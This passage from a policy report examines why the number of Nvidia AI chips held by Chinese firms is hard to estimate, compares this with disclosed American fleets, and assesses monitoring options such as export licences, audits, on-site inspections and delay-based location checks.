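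The distributor then sells the rack to a cloud company in Johor. If the distributor is a private firm, it publishes nothing about the sale. The cloud company knows where the chips are, who rents them and how heavily they are used. But the tenant may be a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal its parent, as with Spring (SG), ByteDance's reported subsidiary in the Norwegian contract.

| Company | What it knows | What it must report | What outsiders can see |
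|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its direct customer | Revenue; details of licensed exports | Total sales and a few large customers' shares, without names |
| Server maker | The chip model and delivery address | Customs declarations; accounts, if listed | Trade totals and company revenue |
| Distributor | The next buyer | Customs declarations, if the chip crosses a border | Usually nothing |
| Cloud company | The chip's location, tenant and use | Details for a US licence, if it serves Chinese firms on a large scale | Sometimes total capacity or revenue |
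| Final user | What the chip is used for | Accounts, if listed | Occasional papers and executives' remarks |

TechSpot reported in 2025 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no information about where Nvidia's high-performance chips were. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that investigators must follow chips through many companies and countries, and that BIS has very few resources for this.

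Even an intermediary's internal records may not show who uses the chips. According to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), Reuters examined documents in which the cloud company Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion of contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary. The documents don't name all the users or prove that any equipment reached China. The contracts come to about $98,000 for each of the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported, well above the $69,400 per chip implied by ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani. Some equipment may therefore appear in two contracts, one for its purchase and one for its resale or rental. The total can't be converted into a number of chips for Alibaba.

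### Changes after delivery

A correct delivery count becomes less accurate with time. New chips may stay in storage until a building or power connection is ready. Epoch AI assumes that the American cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia can also hold chips in stock, and its inventory was $21 billion at the end of 2025.

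Owners rarely announce when old chips fail or go out of use. If High-Flyer's fleet of 10,000 A100s shrank by 5% a year after 2021, about 7,700 would remain in 2026, compared with about 4,400 at 15% a year. Replacements are scarce in China, so owners there have a strong reason to keep old chips running, and a retirement rate taken from American companies could be too high for them.

Resale can cause the same chips to be counted in two fleets. If a hyperscaler sold 5,000 old A800s to a start-up, an estimator who relied on purchase records would still credit them to the hyperscaler. Another estimator might credit them to the start-up, based on its technical paper.

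Chip sharing within corporate groups also makes the counts harder to verify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use, including labs inside larger companies, but it covers no Chinese developers.

### Reasons for secrecy

A Chinese firm that publishes its chip count could face trouble with Washington and with Beijing, which has described Nvidia's chips as a possible security risk. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but a firm that then announced a large H20 fleet would have been publicizing its dependence on Nvidia's chips.

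Foreign cloud companies have their own reasons to hide Chinese customers. Since November 2026, having a large Chinese customer can require them to apply for a US licence. Applications give BIS useful information, but the public doesn't see it. A company that wants to avoid applying has a reason to accept, without checking, a customer's claim that its parent company isn't Chinese.

Nvidia benefits if customers and regulators believe that few of its chips are diverted. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to US senators in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, after the company had played down earlier reports of smuggling. His admission did not include a number that estimators could use.

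### How repetition hides dependence

With so few original figures available, many estimates reuse the same ones. Omdia's 230,000 chips for ByteDance appeared in at least half a dozen outlets, all of which relied on a single count. Research groups also borrow from one another, which is harder to notice because each group publishes its own total. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power depends heavily on Epoch AI's data:

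- Lawful imports of Nvidia and AMD chips: about 463,000 H100e
- Huawei chips: about 701,000 H100e
- Total from Epoch AI's data: about 1.16 million of 2.84 million H100e, or 41%

The smuggling estimates by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI draw on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI itself relies on other estimators. Its 2024 figures for Oracle's Nvidia purchases and for AMD's largest customers come from Omdia alone. Epoch AI acknowledges this and widens its ranges, but the headline number alone doesn't show the added uncertainty.

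### Why American fleets are easier to estimate

Most large American companies don't publish full chip counts either, but they have disclosed more figures that estimators can use as anchors. CoreWeave's are the best. The company reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. From these figures, Epoch AI worked out how much power each added chip needed:

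(360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000 chips) ≈ 1,472 watts per chip

This is within about 1% of the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculated separately from the power rating of Nvidia's servers.

CoreWeave published only its power capacity for 2025, which rose by 490 MW. That increase could power about 333,000 chips if all were Hoppers, or 217,000 if all were B300s, which need more power per chip. The B300s would provide more computing power, equivalent to about 543,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimates that it added 237,000 to 258,000 chips. The range is probably too narrow because it doesn't allow for a different mix. Even so, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

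OpenAI's fleet can be estimated in two largely separate ways. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending is 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate. Fleet size can therefore remain quite uncertain even when a company's power capacity has been disclosed and its spending has been reported.

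| Firm | Best published anchor | What outsiders must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024; power capacity for 2025 | Chip models added in 2025 |
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | Chip models; whether to count Microsoft's chips that serve OpenAI's models |
| Tesla | 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025 | How Tesla converted its chips to H100e |
| Tencent | Capital expenditure | Nvidia's share, chip models and locations |
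| ByteDance | A training cluster of 12,288 chips, described in 2024 | Almost all of the current fleet |

The American figures have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a power figure from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Still, no large Chinese AI company has published a total for its chips or their power use that would allow even the rough checks possible for OpenAI.

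### What could produce better counts

Several measures could give governments, and sometimes the public, better information, but most would record where new chips go and miss those already in China.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could reveal | Main chips it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-licence conditions | In force for licensed chips | Buyer, approved user and quantity | H20s sold before April 2025; smuggled chips |
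| Customer identification by cloud companies | Indirectly required for large Chinese customers since November | User and amount rented | Chips that Chinese firms own; small rentals |
| On-site inspection | Nvidia inspects some sites; an option in a pending US bill | Whether chips are at the declared site | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Audited disclosure | Voluntary | Owner and number, and possibly chip model | Private firms; rented chips, unless the rules include them |
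| Location checks | Nvidia requires them of some foreign cloud companies; an option in a pending US bill | Approximate location | Most older chips; chips kept offline |

#### Export licences

Export licences can provide the most precise records, because an applicant has to name the buyer and the intended user. The US government can also require reports on deliveries. But the government keeps this information confidential, and few Nvidia chips in China arrived under a licence. Nvidia sold nearly all of its H20s before they needed one, and it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal.

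Some chips still need no licence. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Licence records may cover few or none of these chips.

The November rule could improve the records for Southeast Asia. Exporters that use its exclusion for American-owned data centres must report the shipments to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster. Those reports could show how many new chips Oracle receives in Johor. They wouldn't cover chips that arrived before the rule or show which customers use the chips.

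BIS could publish totals by chip model and country without naming any company. This would protect commercial secrets and narrow the range of national estimates, but it would do little to show how many chips ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each have.

#### Customer identification

Cloud companies are the best source of information about rented chips. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers. The rule was not in force when ChinaTalk published its count in 2026, and ChinaTalk urged the government to adopt it or a similar rule. The November 2026 rule has part of the same effect, because a cloud company must find out where its customer's ultimate parent is headquartered to know whether it needs a licence.

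The requirement applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A firm could try to rent smaller amounts from many companies, or rent through a middleman that hides its identity. Splitting rentals among companies is impractical for training a large model, which needs thousands of linked chips, but it could work for inference.

A useful count would require cloud companies to report only the customer's ultimate parent, the chip model and the number of chip-hours. The government wouldn't have to see any data or models, and customers would have good reason to object if cloud companies had to hand over details of their customers' work. But a competitor could use even these figures to work out when a company is training a large model, so cloud companies would want the government to keep the figures confidential.

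#### Inspections and audits

An inspector can compare the serial numbers on chips with the seller's records. Nvidia already inspects some customers' sites after delivery, and checking only a sample can keep the cost down. If a data centre should have 500 racks but 25 are missing, checking 60 randomly chosen racks would reveal the problem more than 95% of the time.

Inspecting a sample of the chips gives a reliable count only if the owner can't prepare for the visit. The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to prevent smuggling, lists "periodic" inspections as one way to monitor exported chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date could move equipment before the inspectors arrive. For a chip count, the more relevant risk is that the owner borrows racks from another site for the day. Unannounced visits to several sites at once would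 prevent this but cost more.

US officials can inspect sites in mainland China only if the Chinese government agrees. Beijing has little reason to let them count the Nvidia chips at its leading companies, since Washington could use the results to design tighter controls.

Audited disclosure wouldn't require foreign inspectors. A company would report how many chips of each model it owned and rented on a given date, and its auditor would check the figures against invoices and equipment records. CoreWeave's filing shows that a listed company can publish its chip total without naming customers. But ordinary accounting rules don't require chip counts, and ByteDance and DeepSeek are private companies that publish no accounts. Auditors could also miss smuggled chips if a company kept them out of its records.

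#### Location checks

Chips can be located roughly by measuring how long they take to answer a message. A server sends a coded request, and the chip replies with a signature that only it should be able to produce. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

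If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within about 300 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but the owner can't make it appear closer by speeding up the signal.

The method is much less useful across short distances. Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, and the difference in signal time is a fraction of a millisecond, so it would be hard to tell whether an H200 delivered to Hong Kong had moved to the mainland. Singapore and Johor are similarly close.

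Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from the servers as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the tool at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The requirement wouldn't cover Oracle's chips in Johor, because Oracle is an American company.

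Nvidia's location-tracking tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to Radar Digital. That is a little over 1% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia was expected to offer the tool first for Blackwell, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, so it may never cover many older Hoppers.

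The Chip Security Act could extend monitoring much further. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The act was not yet law, and the version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the monitoring requirement, which might not take effect until the end of 2027. That version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but apparently not those that stay where they are.

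The bill may not lead to electronic tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the requirement could also be met with inspections or companies' own statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

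The basic technique works. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Neither example shows that the technique would work against owners trying to defeat it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if someone fakes the signals or breaks into the protected part of a chip. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have a machine in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China.

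CSIS also warns that tracking requirements could weaken foreign customers' trust in American chips. Buyers may fear that a location-reporting feature could also leak data or let someone disable the chip. According to The Decoder, experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without weakening security. Buyers would still have to trust Nvidia's software and any later updates.

Beijing is unlikely to accept that risk, since it has already questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20. Chinese owners could also keep their chips off the public internet. If a chip stopped responding, Nvidia would know that something had changed, but not whether the chip had been smuggled, had failed or was in storage. Even if a chip responded correctly from Malaysia, Nvidia wouldn't know who was renting it.
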